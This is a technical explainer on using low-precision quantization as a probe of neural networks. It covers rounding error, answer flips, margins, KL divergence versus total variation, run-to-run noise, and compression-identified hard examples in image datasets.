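# Using low-precision quantization to analyse the robustness of neural networks

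## How quantization works and how rounding can test a network

Quantization rounds each number in a neural network to the nearest value on a coarse grid, so that the number needs fewer bits. Engineers do it mostly to save memory and time. GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, takes up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, while NVIDIA's B200 graphics processor holds 192 gigabytes (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023, *AWQ*). At 4 bits per number, the model would take up about 88 gigabytes.

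Rounding makes a network smaller, but almost every rounded number is slightly wrong, and these errors can change the network's answers. Someone who wants a smaller network tries to limit these changes. But rounding is also a disturbance of known size that anyone can apply to a finished network. Comparing the network before and after rounding can reveal which answers change easily and what the weights contain.

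### Weights, activations and number formats

A neural network computes its output through many multiplications and additions. Its weights are numbers set during training and stay the same for every input. Its activations are the intermediate results that it computes for each input and passes from layer to layer. Quantization can round either to a coarser grid of values. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), moving from 32 to 8 bits cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed to multiply matrices by a factor of 16.

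Most networks train with 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers. Each number has a sign bit, exponent bits that set how large or small it can be, and fraction bits that set how finely it separates neighbouring values. The standard 32-bit format, FP32, has 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The two common 16-bit formats are FP16, which has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, and BF16, which keeps the 8 exponent bits of FP32 but has only 7 fraction bits. At 8 bits, a network can use integers (INT8), which give 256 evenly spaced values, or a floating-point format (FP8).

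Four bits give only 16 patterns, and the spacing of the values they represent starts to matter. *Is 4 Bits Enough for EEG Sleep Staging?* (2026), a benchmark of low-precision formats, contrasts the evenly spaced values of 4-bit integers with those of the usual 4-bit floating-point format. The floating-point format has 15 distinct values, which are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with their negatives. They are closer together near zero than near the maximum.

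Researchers call the trained network the full-precision model and its rounded version a quantized copy. "Full precision" usually means 32 or 16 bits, though the term is becoming less strict as networks are trained with fewer bits. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) reports training runs in 8-bit formats whose loss curves almost overlap with the 16-bit curve, and *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training in a 4-bit format.

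### The uniform quantizer

The plainest quantizer spaces its grid evenly between the smallest and the largest weight. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, use it in this form, where w is a weight and b is the bit width, the number of bits per stored number:

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

code = round((w − min) / s)

restored value = code × s + min

With b bits, there are 2^b grid values with 2^b − 1 gaps between them. The width of each gap is the step size, s. The computer stores each weight's code, a whole number from 0 to 2^b − 1, and keeps s and min to restore an approximate weight from it.

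Suppose a toy network has a single neuron with four weights, −0.30, −0.07, 0.12 and 0.45, which span a range of 0.75. At 2 bits, the range is divided into three gaps of width s = 0.25. At 4 bits, it is divided into fifteen gaps of width s = 0.05. For the weight 0.12 at 2 bits, (0.12 + 0.30) / 0.25 = 1.68, which rounds to code 2. That code converts back to 2 × 0.25 − 0.30 = 0.20.

| Weight | Code at 2 bits | Restored | Code at 4 bits | Restored |
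|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| −0.07 | 1 | −0.05 | 5 | −0.05 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.10 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 0.45 | 15 | 0.45 |

The neuron multiplies each weight by the matching input and adds up the results. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), its score is 0.20 at full precision, 0.30 at 2 bits and 0.20 at 4 bits. Suppose the network answers "yes" whenever the score exceeds 0.25. The full-precision model and the 4-bit copy answer "no", and the 2-bit copy answers "yes". This input is a flip for the 2-bit copy, meaning that the copy's answer differs from the full-precision model's, whether or not either answer is right.

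The score stayed the same at 4 bits partly by luck. Rounding moved one weight up by 0.02 and another down by 0.02, and for this input the errors cancel. For the input (1, −1, 1, 1) they add up, and the score falls from 0.34 to 0.30. At 2 bits the score is 0.40. The answer doesn't change in either case because the original score was further from the threshold than the first input's. The same rounded weights can therefore change the answer for one input but not another, and most analytic uses of quantization build on this.

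### How large the error is

Rounding moves a number within the grid's range by at most half a step, s/2. In the example, this limit is 0.125 at 2 bits and 0.025 at 4 bits, and the largest actual errors are 0.08 and 0.02.

The typical error is smaller than the limit. If the weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between two grid values, the error e lies evenly between −s/2 and s/2, and its variance is the average of e² over that interval:

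(1/s) × ∫ e² de, from −s/2 to s/2 = s²/12

The root-mean-square error is therefore s/√12, or about 0.29 of a step. Under the same assumption, the average absolute error is a quarter of a step, and Lin and colleagues found roughly that value in practice. Adding one bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

The step size depends on the range, and a single unusual weight can greatly widen the range. Adding a fifth weight of 3.45 to the example increases the range from 0.75 to 3.75 and the 4-bit step to 0.25, so the four original weights round to the same values as they did at 2 bits. An engineer can choose a narrower range and clip the outlier to its edge, which gives the outlier a large error but reduces the error in the other weights. Nagel and colleagues treat this trade-off as the central choice in setting up a quantizer.

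Another remedy is to give different parts of the network their own grids. One grid may serve a whole weight matrix, one channel of it (the weights that feed a single output), or a group of, for example, 128 consecutive weights. Smaller groups contain fewer outliers each, but each group needs its own stored step and minimum. If both take 16 bits, b-bit weights in groups of g take b + 32/g bits each. For 4-bit weights, that is 4.25 bits in groups of 128 and 5 bits in groups of 32, so two models described as "4-bit" can differ by 0.75 bits per weight.

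The number of weights that share a grid can greatly affect a copy's accuracy. In 2021, Nagel and colleagues rounded only the weights of MobileNetV2, an image classifier, to 4 bits, with each grid running from the minimum weight to the maximum. Accuracy fell from 71.72% to 0.59% with one grid per matrix and to 18.40% with one per channel. Formats have improved a lot since then, and the current 4-bit floating-point formats use small blocks. MXFP4 shares one 8-bit scale among 32 numbers, and NVFP4 shares one among 16. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) compares 4-bit formats on six language models, and NVFP4 was the most accurate on all six.

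### What gets rounded, and when

Rounding only the weights changes the network once, so the weight errors are the same for every input. Rounding the activations as well adds an error that depends on the input. It also requires a range for the activations, which engineers either estimate from sample inputs or compute as each input arrives. Engineers write W4A16 for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 when both have 8 bits. In the same 2021 experiments, MobileNetV2 with only its activations rounded had 70.96% accuracy at 8 bits, 64.58% at 6 and 0.53% at 4.

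Rounding a network's weights produces a slightly different network that can be run on the same input. Rounding its activations can also erase a small difference between two inputs, since 0.51 and 0.53 may round to the same value. This matters when an attacker has introduced the difference.

Most quantized networks keep some parts at higher precision. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* uses 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations in the large matrix multiplications and leaves other parts, such as the attention computation and the output layer, at 16 bits. Khan and T round seven weight matrices in every layer and nothing else. A claim that a network "survives 4 bits" therefore applies only to the rounded parts.

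Post-training quantization rounds a finished network without training it again. Quantization-aware training includes the rounding during training, so that the weights can adapt to the grid. The rounding function is flat between its jumps and gives no useful slope to train on, so this method substitutes an approximate slope. Nagel and colleagues found that quantization-aware training generally recovers more accuracy at low bit widths, but it requires a training run and labelled data. An analyst will usually want post-training quantization, because quantization-aware training changes the weights through both rounding and further learning, which makes it unclear which of the two caused a changed answer.

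Round-to-nearest rounds each weight independently. Two widely used methods reduce the error this causes. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights in turn and, after each one, adjusts those not yet rounded to offset the error. AWQ (Lin and colleagues) reduces the error on the weights that are multiplied by the largest activations by scaling them up before rounding and scaling down the matching inputs.

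The quantization method affects how strongly rounding disturbs the network. On OPT-6.7B, an older language model, plain rounding to 3 bits raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 10.86 to 23.54, while AWQ raised it only to 11.39. The gaps between current 4-bit methods are much smaller. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* reports that its own scheme's perplexity is 0.2 to 0.3 higher than that of more accurate schemes on some models. Still, two experiments at the same bit width are comparable only if they also use the same method and group size.

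Many of the experiments use simulated quantization instead of running a network in low precision. The program rounds each weight, converts it back to its original scale, and stores it as an ordinary 16-bit or 32-bit number. The network then runs on normal hardware with the rounding errors in place, but is no faster or smaller than before. This is nearly always enough for studying a network's behaviour.

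### Why rounding can serve as a test

Plain rounding is deterministic, so two people who round the same weights with the same settings get the same copy, whereas random noise gives a new copy with every draw. The comparison needs no labels, because it checks the copy's answer against the network's answer before rounding, and it needs no training.

The bit width sets how strongly rounding disturbs the network. When Khan and T rounded Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in groups of 128, the rounded copy's answers differed from an 8-bit copy's on 15.8% of multiple-choice questions at 6 bits, 32.4% at 5, 50.6% at 4 and 74.3% at 3. For the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 9.8% at 6 bits and 18.5% at 5. The same bit width therefore disturbs some networks more than others, so an analyst has to find the useful range for each.

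The measurement gets noisy when the rounding is mild. The 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B disagreed with the 16-bit original on 5.0% of the questions, partly because the simulation stores the restored weights at 16 bits, which rounds them again. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, reports that 16-bit arithmetic also rounds the output scores, so the two leading choices tie exactly at a median of 1.16% of positions in a text. These ties account for most flips when the disturbance is very small. Rounding always produces the same weights, but the calculation that uses them may vary. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) traces differences between kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, in language models running at 8 bits.

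Flips are worth counting because accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show that if a model and its copy both score 60%, the share of questions that both get right may be anything from 20% to 60%. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found accuracy within 2% of the original for six quantization schemes, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Rababah and colleagues have since seen the same pattern in newer models. Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another on multiple-choice questions would raise their figures by a further 20 to 40%.

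The margin and total variation also help describe a flip. The margin is the gap between the scores of the model's first and second choices. Total variation measures how far the copy's probabilities have moved overall. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probability distributions, and it ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and its copy gives them 0.46, 0.49 and 0.05. The answer has flipped, the original margin was 0.05, and the total variation is 0.04. An answer with a small margin is easily changed, and a formula links the spread of margins to the number of flips.

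To test whether a result depends on rounding specifically, a researcher can add a matched-noise control, which is a copy of the network whose weights carry random noise of the same size as the rounding error. If the noisy copy gives the same result, any disturbance of that size might produce it.

Researchers have used rounding to study three questions about networks. One is which inputs are fragile. Inputs for which mild rounding changes the network's answer may be the ones that are hard for it or that it gets wrong, so a score based on disagreement between the original and rounded networks could identify them. The common measure of such a score is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case (here, a wrong answer) above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

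Another question is whether measured robustness is real. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make the network give a wrong answer. Quantized networks sometimes seem to resist such inputs, but rounding also interferes with the gradients, the slopes that many attacks follow to find the alteration. The apparent resistance may then be gradient masking, where the network is still easy to fool but the attacks lack useful gradients.

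The remaining question is what the weights hold, which matters most for unlearning, or changing a trained model so that it no longer shows specified knowledge. Rounding to a coarse grid can undo a small change to a weight. If further training moves the example's third weight from 0.12 to 0.16, the full-precision model changes, and so does the 4-bit copy, where the weight now rounds to 0.15 instead of 0.10. At 2 bits, both values round to 0.20, so the training does not change the copy.

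## Why rounding changes some answers and not others

Dutta and colleagues found that a quantized copy can keep nearly the same accuracy while many of its answers flip. This can happen because the copy's new errors can offset the answers it newly gets right.

Most of the answers that change were nearly tied with another answer before rounding. The number of near ties and how far rounding moves the scores together give a good estimate of the share of answers that change.

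### Counting what changed

Rababah and colleagues sort questions into a two-by-two table by whether the original model and the copy got each one right. In one case, they test Vicuna-7B, an older language model, on Winogrande, a benchmark of two-option questions about what a pronoun refers to. The original and its 6-bit copy both score 52%.

| | Copy right | Copy wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 29.4% | 22.6% | 52% |
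| Original wrong | 22.6% | 25.4% | 48% |
| Total | 52% | 48% | 100% |

Rababah and colleagues report the top-left cell, the 29.4% of questions that both models answered correctly, which they call correctness agreement. The other cells follow by subtraction. The copy got 22.6% of the questions wrong that the original got right, and got another 22.6% right that the original got wrong, so 45.2% of the answers changed while accuracy stayed at 52%. Two unrelated models with 52% accuracy would both be right on about 27% of the questions by chance, so an overlap of 29.4% is very weak. Vicuna is barely better than guessing on Winogrande, so it probably has many near ties between answers.

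Correctness agreement is the share of questions that both the original model and its quantized copy answer correctly, so subtracting it from 100% can overstate the flip rate. Its highest value in the study is 0.682, for Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions. The paper equates this with a flip rate of 31.8%, but that figure includes questions that both models got wrong. The original scored 80.8% and the copy 71.0%, so 12.6% of the questions went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, or 15.4% in total. Both models failed the other 16.4%, where they may or may not have given the same wrong answer, so the true flip rate is between 15.4% and 31.8%.

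The results also give reason to doubt that rounding caused all of these changes. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.1% to 62.8% on ARC at 8 bits, then only to 62.0% at 4 bits. The step size at 4 bits is about 17 times the step size at 8 bits, so if rounding were the only cause, most of the drop should have come at 4 bits. Something else probably also differed between the original and the copies, such as the software that ran them. The study still shows clearly that accuracy figures can conceal flips, but it isn't a reliable guide to how many flips 8-bit rounding causes.

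### From margins to a flip rate

Felicio made a much larger set of measurements, on 802 altered copies of 19 open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. There were nine kinds of alteration:

- plain rounding to between 3 and 8 bits, GPTQ and AWQ
- rounding of the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results that a model reuses as a text gets longer
- three kinds of pruning, which sets some weights to zero
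- removal of whole layers
- random Gaussian noise on the weights.

The five text collections were school mathematics problems, exam questions, a mix of the mathematics problems and exam questions in Portuguese, Wikipedia articles continued by each model, and human-written Wikipedia articles.

A language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each position in a text is a separate decision. Felicio gave the original and the copy the same preceding text at each position, even where the copy would have written something else. Otherwise, after one early flip, the two models would be continuing different texts, and their later choices would not be comparable.

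The calculation is easier with the margin written as a difference of logarithms, g = ln p₁ − ln p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the first and second choices. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 give a margin of 0.105 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At a margin of 1 nat, the first choice is 2.7 times as likely as the second.

Rounding changes the margin by some amount Δg. The answer flips when Δg is negative and larger in magnitude than the margin, because the second choice then scores higher than the first.

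Suppose rounding raises the margin by exactly 0.2 nats in half of the positions and lowers it by 0.2 nats in the other half. Only positions with a margin below 0.2 nats can flip. Suppose also that margins near zero have a density of 0.1 per nat, so 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of positions have a margin below 0.2 nats. In a text with 10,000 positions, that is 200 positions. Rounding lowers the margin past zero in 100 of these, which flips them, and raises it in the other 100. The flip rate is therefore 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

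Real shifts vary in size. Shifts of size d flip a share ρ × d / 2 of the positions, where ρ is the density of margins at zero, so averaging over all sizes gives:

flip rate ≈ ρ × mean |Δg| / 2

The density in the example is realistic. For Gemma-3-4B, one of Google's smaller open models, Felicio estimated 0.097 per nat.

The formula works if shifts go up as often as down, their size doesn't depend on the margin, and they are small enough that the density hardly changes over the distance they cover. Felicio found that a median of 50.4% of shifts went down at positions with small margins. The measured flip rate was between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted rate, depending on the text collection. The formula leaves out flips in which a third choice overtakes both leaders. Swaps between the top two accounted for a median of 87% of flips under mild to moderate disturbance.

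So the same rounding should flip many more answers on inputs where a model is unsure. Khan and Tiwari (2026) make a direct comparison in *Sirius-Tiamat*, using Laya, a 421-million-parameter network that reads a text and a question and gives a probability for each of several named options. They rounded Laya and tested it on 1,221 synthetic items that resemble its training data and on 800 public benchmark questions that don't.

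| | Items like the training data | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin | 5.7 nats | 0.7 nats |
| Items with a margin below 1 nat | 4% | 59% |
| Answers flipped at 6 bits | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Answers flipped at 4 bits | 4.3% | 21.4% |

Most of the flips on the public benchmarks made little difference to accuracy. At 4 bits there were 171 flips, of which 52 changed a right answer to a wrong one, 48 changed a wrong answer to a right one, and 71 replaced one wrong answer with another.

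The margin also predicts which answers will flip, as long as the rounding is mild. On Laya's synthetic test items, ranking by the original margin separated flipped from unflipped answers with an AUROC of 0.99 at 8 bits, 0.98 at 6 bits and 0.91 at 4 bits. At 3 bits the AUROC fell to 0.78, because the shifts had become large enough to flip answers with wide margins too. The upward and downward shifts also no longer balanced. By Khan and Tiwari's fit, rounding lowered the first choice's margin by an average of about 0.4 nats at 4 bits and more than 1 nat at 3 bits. The simple formula is therefore safest at higher bit widths.

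### KL divergence and total variation

Reports on compressed language models often give neither flips nor margins. They give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the copy's probabilities q have moved from the original's probabilities p:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

The sum is over all possible next tokens, and researchers usually average the result over the positions in a text. Knowing how KL and the number of flips grow helps to convert a reported KL into a number of flips.

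If two options are tied at 0.50 each and rounding shifts the margin between them by 0.2 nats, the probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.45, the total variation is 0.05 and the KL divergence is 0.005. A shift of 0.4 nats makes the probabilities about 0.60 and 0.40, the total variation 0.10 and the KL divergence 0.020. Doubling the shift here doubles the total variation but quadruples the KL divergence.

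KL is zero when the two distributions match and positive whenever they differ, so it has a minimum where they match. Near that minimum, it rises with the square of the shift between them. According to the margin formula, flips rise in proportion to the shift, so for small shifts they rise with the square root of KL. Felicio fitted the exponent for each model and text collection and found averages from 0.48 on natural text to 0.53 on mathematics, close to the expected 0.5.

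Because the number of flips grows roughly with the square root of KL, a drop in KL can overstate the drop in flips. Google released versions of Gemma-3 that it had trained for a 4-bit format. Their KL was 29% to 57% of that of ordinary Gemma-3 models rounded to the same format, but they had 55% to 77% as many flips. The square roots of 0.29 and 0.57 are 0.54 and 0.75, very close to the observed range.

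KL is also hard to use because its conversion to a flip rate depends on the text. The multiplier between √KL and the flip rate ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across 54 combinations of model and text. Most of this variation comes from averaging KL over positions. Suppose one text has a KL of 0.01 at each of four positions, while another has 0.04 at one position and zero at the other three. Both average 0.01. But the chance of a flip at each position scales with √KL, which averages 0.10 in the first text and 0.05 in the second, so the second should have half as many flips. Mathematics problems resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

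Total variation avoids this problem because it already grows in proportion to the shift at each position. Across the 802 copies, the flip rate divided by the mean total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The mean total variation therefore approximates the flip rate without a fitted constant. A copy with a mean total variation of 3% would usually flip between 2.7% and 3.9% of its tokens.

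No exact law underlies this near equality. Felicio proves a weaker result, that an answer can flip only if the total variation at that position is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities. This allows far more flips than occur, and the copies reached a median of only 16% of the limit.

A simplified case with two options shows why the ratio is about one. A small margin shift of Δg moves roughly p(1 − p) × |Δg| of probability from one option to the other, which is a quarter of |Δg| at a tie and less than a twentieth of it at a margin of 3 nats. If margins have the same density ρ everywhere, these contributions add up to ρ × mean |Δg| / 2, because the area under p(1 − p) from a margin of zero upwards is one half. The flip rate is also ρ × mean |Δg| / 2, so the ratio is one.

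Real texts differ from this case in two ways. Large margins are rarer than small ones, which reduces total variation and raises the ratio. Options outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which increases total variation and lowers the ratio. In Felicio's data, both effects were strongest on text with many plausible continuations, and they largely cancelled out.

Total variation is better than KL divergence for comparing numbers from different reports. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked which copy had the smaller divergence. Across different models and texts, the copy with more flips had the smaller KL divergence in 10.8% of pairs, and the smaller total variation in 1.3%. Within a single model and text, the KL figure was only 0.2%, so KL is still a good way to rank methods in one experiment.

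Felicio also tried the measures on speculative decoding, where a small, fast model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts those that match its own choice. Total variation predicted the acceptance rate with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. KL had errors of 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and about 18% to 22% on code.

### Where these rules break down

The square-root rule holds up to a KL of about 0.25 nats, which covers plain rounding from 8 to 5 bits and most models at 4 bits. Above 1 nat, about 1.2 times as many answers flip as the rule predicts. The rule fails completely with 2-bit weights, where KL reaches 8 to 18 nats and 94% to 100% of the answers flip, so the flip rate can hardly increase further. The ratio of flips to total variation changes less, staying at 75% to 98% of its usual value.

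As a harder test, Felicio measured eight of the original models on Python programs, with pass criteria fixed in advance. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05. KL did badly because different kinds of alteration no longer followed the same curve, and some deviated from it by as much as 43%. In a further test on three models from outside the original study, the median ratio on code fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and to 0.987 for Granite, just below its pass mark of 0.99. These failures are small, since total variation overestimated the typical number of flips by about a tenth at worst.

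Laya had much larger ones. For weight rounding on items like its training data, Khan and Tiwari found a median ratio of 0.92, in line with the language models. On the public benchmarks it was 1.83, although they had predicted a ratio below 0.6. They suspect that the many near ties are responsible, but did not test this.

Deleting layers gave a ratio of 0.07. Removing the top six produced a total variation of 44% but changed only 0.7% of the answers. Laya became far less confident in nearly everything while keeping its options in the same order. Total variation can't distinguish a loss of confidence from a change of ranking, so it predicts flips only for disturbances that leave overall confidence roughly unchanged, as rounding usually does.

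### Rounding behaves much like random noise

At a given KL, the number of flips mostly doesn't depend on the kind of compression. Felicio found that every compression method shifted the margins between 0.915 and 1.005 times as much as Gaussian noise did at the same KL. The flip rates of all nine kinds of alteration also stayed within 5.5% of a common curve on average, with layer removal the furthest from it.

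The number of flipped answers depends on the network's margins and the size of the disturbance, and hardly at all on where the grid values fall. This mostly supports using rounding as a probe. But a high flip count is not evidence of a special weakness to low precision, since a matched-noise control should give about the same count.

Two copies with equal flip rates may change different answers, and those changes may affect accuracy very differently. Felicio compared two pruning methods on Gemma-3-4B at the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while the other raised it by 4.8.

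### Image classifiers and the decision boundary

Research on classifiers describes near ties using a decision boundary, the set of inputs for which two classes get equal scores. Rounding the weights moves this boundary slightly, so inputs close to it may end up on the other side. If rounding changes no class score by more than η, an input whose top score leads by more than 2η keeps its answer, because at worst the top score drops by η and a rival rises by η.

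In *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) rounded eight image and text networks to 8-bit integers or 16-bit floating-point numbers using TensorFlow Lite and Core ML, Google's and Apple's tools for running networks on phones. Inputs whose predicted class changed tended to have similar probabilities for the top two classes. To test this, they took the inputs that changed and an equal number that didn't, and trained a simple model to tell the two groups apart using a measure of uncertainty. The margin, which is the gap between the top two probabilities, worked better than the other measures they tried, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.97 depending on the network and data.

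They also tried to remove the flips by training the original network further on the inputs whose answers had changed. The total number of flips didn't fall, because new ones appeared elsewhere. One would expect this if the extra training moves the boundary away from some inputs and closer to others.

In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) measured how strongly flips cluster near the boundary. The experiments used small networks on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For CIFAR-10, Kiselev grouped the 20% of test images with the smallest margins into a band and counted flips inside and outside it. The table shows the results for plain weight rounding on a 10,000-image subset. The last column can be calculated from the other two and the band's 20% share.

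| Bit width | Flips among all images | Flips inside the low-margin band | Share of all flips inside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.4% | 16.9% | over 99% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 39.8% | 67% |
| 3 | 26.2% | 53.5% | 41% |

Almost every flip was in the band at 6 bits, but most were outside it at 3 bits. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, 6-bit rounding lowered accuracy by only 0.29 points but changed 5.3% of all answers and 24.5% of those in the band. These classifiers were weak, about 55% accurate on the subset and 70% on the full dataset, so they probably had more near ties than a modern network would. Even so, the pattern matches Laya's, where the margin also predicted flips less well as the rounding got coarser. To find the inputs closest to the boundary, an analyst should therefore use the mildest rounding that still produces enough flips to count.

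Test images show only the parts of the boundary near them. Kiselev also examined the space between them by taking a two-dimensional slice through the space of possible inputs, laying a grid over it and marking each cell whose corners belonged to different classes. The marked cells trace the boundary. The difference between two traces is the number of cells marked in only one of them, as a share of all cells marked in either. For a small network trained on digits, 8-bit rounding changed none of the test answers, yet this difference was 43%. At 4 bits it was 97%, while accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 97.3%. The boundary had moved nearly everywhere, but mostly through regions without test images. The differences are large partly because the measure is strict, since a thin line that moves by one cell no longer overlaps its old position.

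Near ties don't explain every flip. The lowest AUROC that Hu and colleagues found, 0.63, is only slightly better than guessing, and a bad conversion can overturn many confident answers. When Khan and Tiwari converted Laya with PyTorch's standard 8-bit method for processors, 30% of its answers on the synthetic items changed. Only about 5% of those items had a margin below 1 nat, so most of the changed answers had not been close. Nearly all the damage came from one kind of layer, and keeping it at full precision reduced the flips to 2.9%. The PyTorch method rounds activations as well as weights, and Khan and Tiwari think that a few very large activations in that layer made the rounding grid too coarse for the rest, though they did not inspect the activations. An unusually high flip rate at 8 bits, or many flips among confident answers, is a reason to check the conversion before drawing conclusions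 about the network.

### Flips without any extra rounding

Some answers change even in uncompressed models. One cause is that 16-bit arithmetic can round the scores of the two leading choices to the same value, and an arbitrary rule then breaks the tie. In BF16, for example, output scores between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of 0.125. In Felicio's models, the share of positions with such ties ranged from 0.15% to 6.21%.

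Ties also make the margin formula unreliable, because the coarse scores leave no margins between zero and the first rounding step. With BF16 scores, the estimated density of margins at zero was negative for 50 of the 54 combinations of model and text, though a density cannot be negative. Computing only the output scores in 32 bits fixes this. For Gemma-3-4B, it changed the estimate from −0.012 to the 0.097 used above.

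Another cause is the order of the calculations. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may change with the number of inputs in a batch, the kernel or the program that runs the model. Felicio ran the same uncompressed model on two kernels and found a different top choice at 0.20% of positions. A simulated 4-bit copy and the same copy running on a real 4-bit kernel also differed at 0.20% of positions, so the simulation itself added no visible error.

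*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures how many decisions change when a model is simply restarted, using two decision-making models, Clef and Clef-flash. Restarting the same 4-bit version changed up to 22 decisions for Clef and 20 for Clef-flash, while rounding to 4 bits changed 136 for Clef and 139 for Clef-flash. The effect of rounding is real, but a single run includes background noise about a seventh as large as that effect. Restarting the 16-bit versions changed only 4 decisions for Clef and none for Clef-flash, so a researcher who measures the noise only on the original model would underestimate it.

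Changing the software and the precision together makes the result harder to interpret. An 8-bit version of Clef-flash differed from the 16-bit version on 51 decisions when both ran in the same program, but it differed from a reference in another program on only 47. The second comparison also includes the change of software, yet it shows fewer differences because some of the changes cancelled out.

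Using 32-bit arithmetic can eliminate the background changes in a model's answers. Khan and Tiwari reran Laya in 32 bits with different batch sizes and with the items in reverse order, and none of its 2,294 answers changed. Switching to BF16 arithmetic changed 21 answers, 18 of them on the public benchmarks, which have many near ties. All of these runs used one machine and one version of the software, so moving to another system could still change some answers.

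The number of answers that flip is more stable than the set of inputs whose answers flip. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, restarting the 4-bit model changed the total number of flips by no more than two, but changed which near-tie decisions flipped in some cases. A single comparison is therefore enough to estimate how many answers rounding changes. We need repeated runs of both versions, or a comparison between whole populations of models, before calling a particular input fragile or treating its flip as a sign of an error.

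## Finding hard and under-represented images with compressed classifiers

Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, searched for fragile images by comparing populations of networks instead of one network with its compressed copy. They trained 30 classifiers at each level of compression and looked for images that the compressed and uncompressed populations classified differently. They proposed giving these images to a human auditor, since nobody can inspect a whole dataset and the comparison needs no labels.

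The method began in 2019, when Hooker and other co-authors compared pruned and unpruned networks on photograph collections such as ImageNet. The images on which the two groups disagreed were often atypical or noisy, and people also found them harder to classify. Many had several prominent objects or unreliable, fine-grained labels. The 2020 paper added 8-bit rounding and looked at errors by sex and age. It also renamed these images from pruning-identified exemplars to compression-identified exemplars.

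### Two definitions of an exemplar

Both definitions treat each network's label for an image as a vote. Under the modal definition, an image is an exemplar if the most frequent label differs between the two populations. The taxicab definition uses the size of the change in the votes:

d = Σ |bᵢ − vᵢ|

Here bᵢ is the number of uncompressed networks that chose label i, and vᵢ is the number of compressed networks that did. An auditor ranks all the images by d and inspects, for example, the top 1%.

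Suppose 30 uncompressed and 30 compressed networks vote on whether the person in each of four photographs is blond.

| Image | Uncompressed votes (blond / not) | Compressed votes (blond / not) | Modal exemplar? | Taxicab distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 / 1 | 28 / 2 | No | 2 |
| B | 16 / 14 | 14 / 16 | Yes | 4 |
| C | 29 / 1 | 20 / 10 | No | 18 |
| D | 24 / 6 | 9 / 21 | Yes | 30 |

Image B is a modal exemplar even though only two votes moved, while image C is not one despite nine votes moving. Ranking by taxicab distance d puts C well above B. With 30 votes per population, the largest possible d is 60, and dividing d by 60 gives the total variation distance between the two sets of vote shares.

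### The CelebA experiment

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for each face. Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, to decide whether the person had blond hair. They pruned networks gradually during training, removing between 30% and 99% of the weights. They also tried two kinds of 8-bit post-training quantization: a hybrid method with 8-bit weights, and a fixed-point method that uses 100 training images to set its ranges.

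| Compression | Accuracy on all images | Modal exemplars | Accuracy on the exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.73% | | |
| 8-bit, hybrid | 94.65% | 404 | 48.90% |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 94.65% | 414 | 48.13% |
| 30% pruned | 94.75% | 555 | 49.82% |
| 70% pruned | 94.44% | 990 | 52.61% |
| 90% pruned | 94.07% | 3,229 | 50.41% |
| 95% pruned | 93.39% | 5,057 | 45.57% |
| 99% pruned | 90.98% | 8,754 | 39.84% |

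Rounding to 8 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points but changed the majority label for more than 400 images. Pruning 90% of the weights changed the label for about eight times as many. Hooker and colleagues took the low accuracy on these images as a sign that the method finds the hardest examples in the data.

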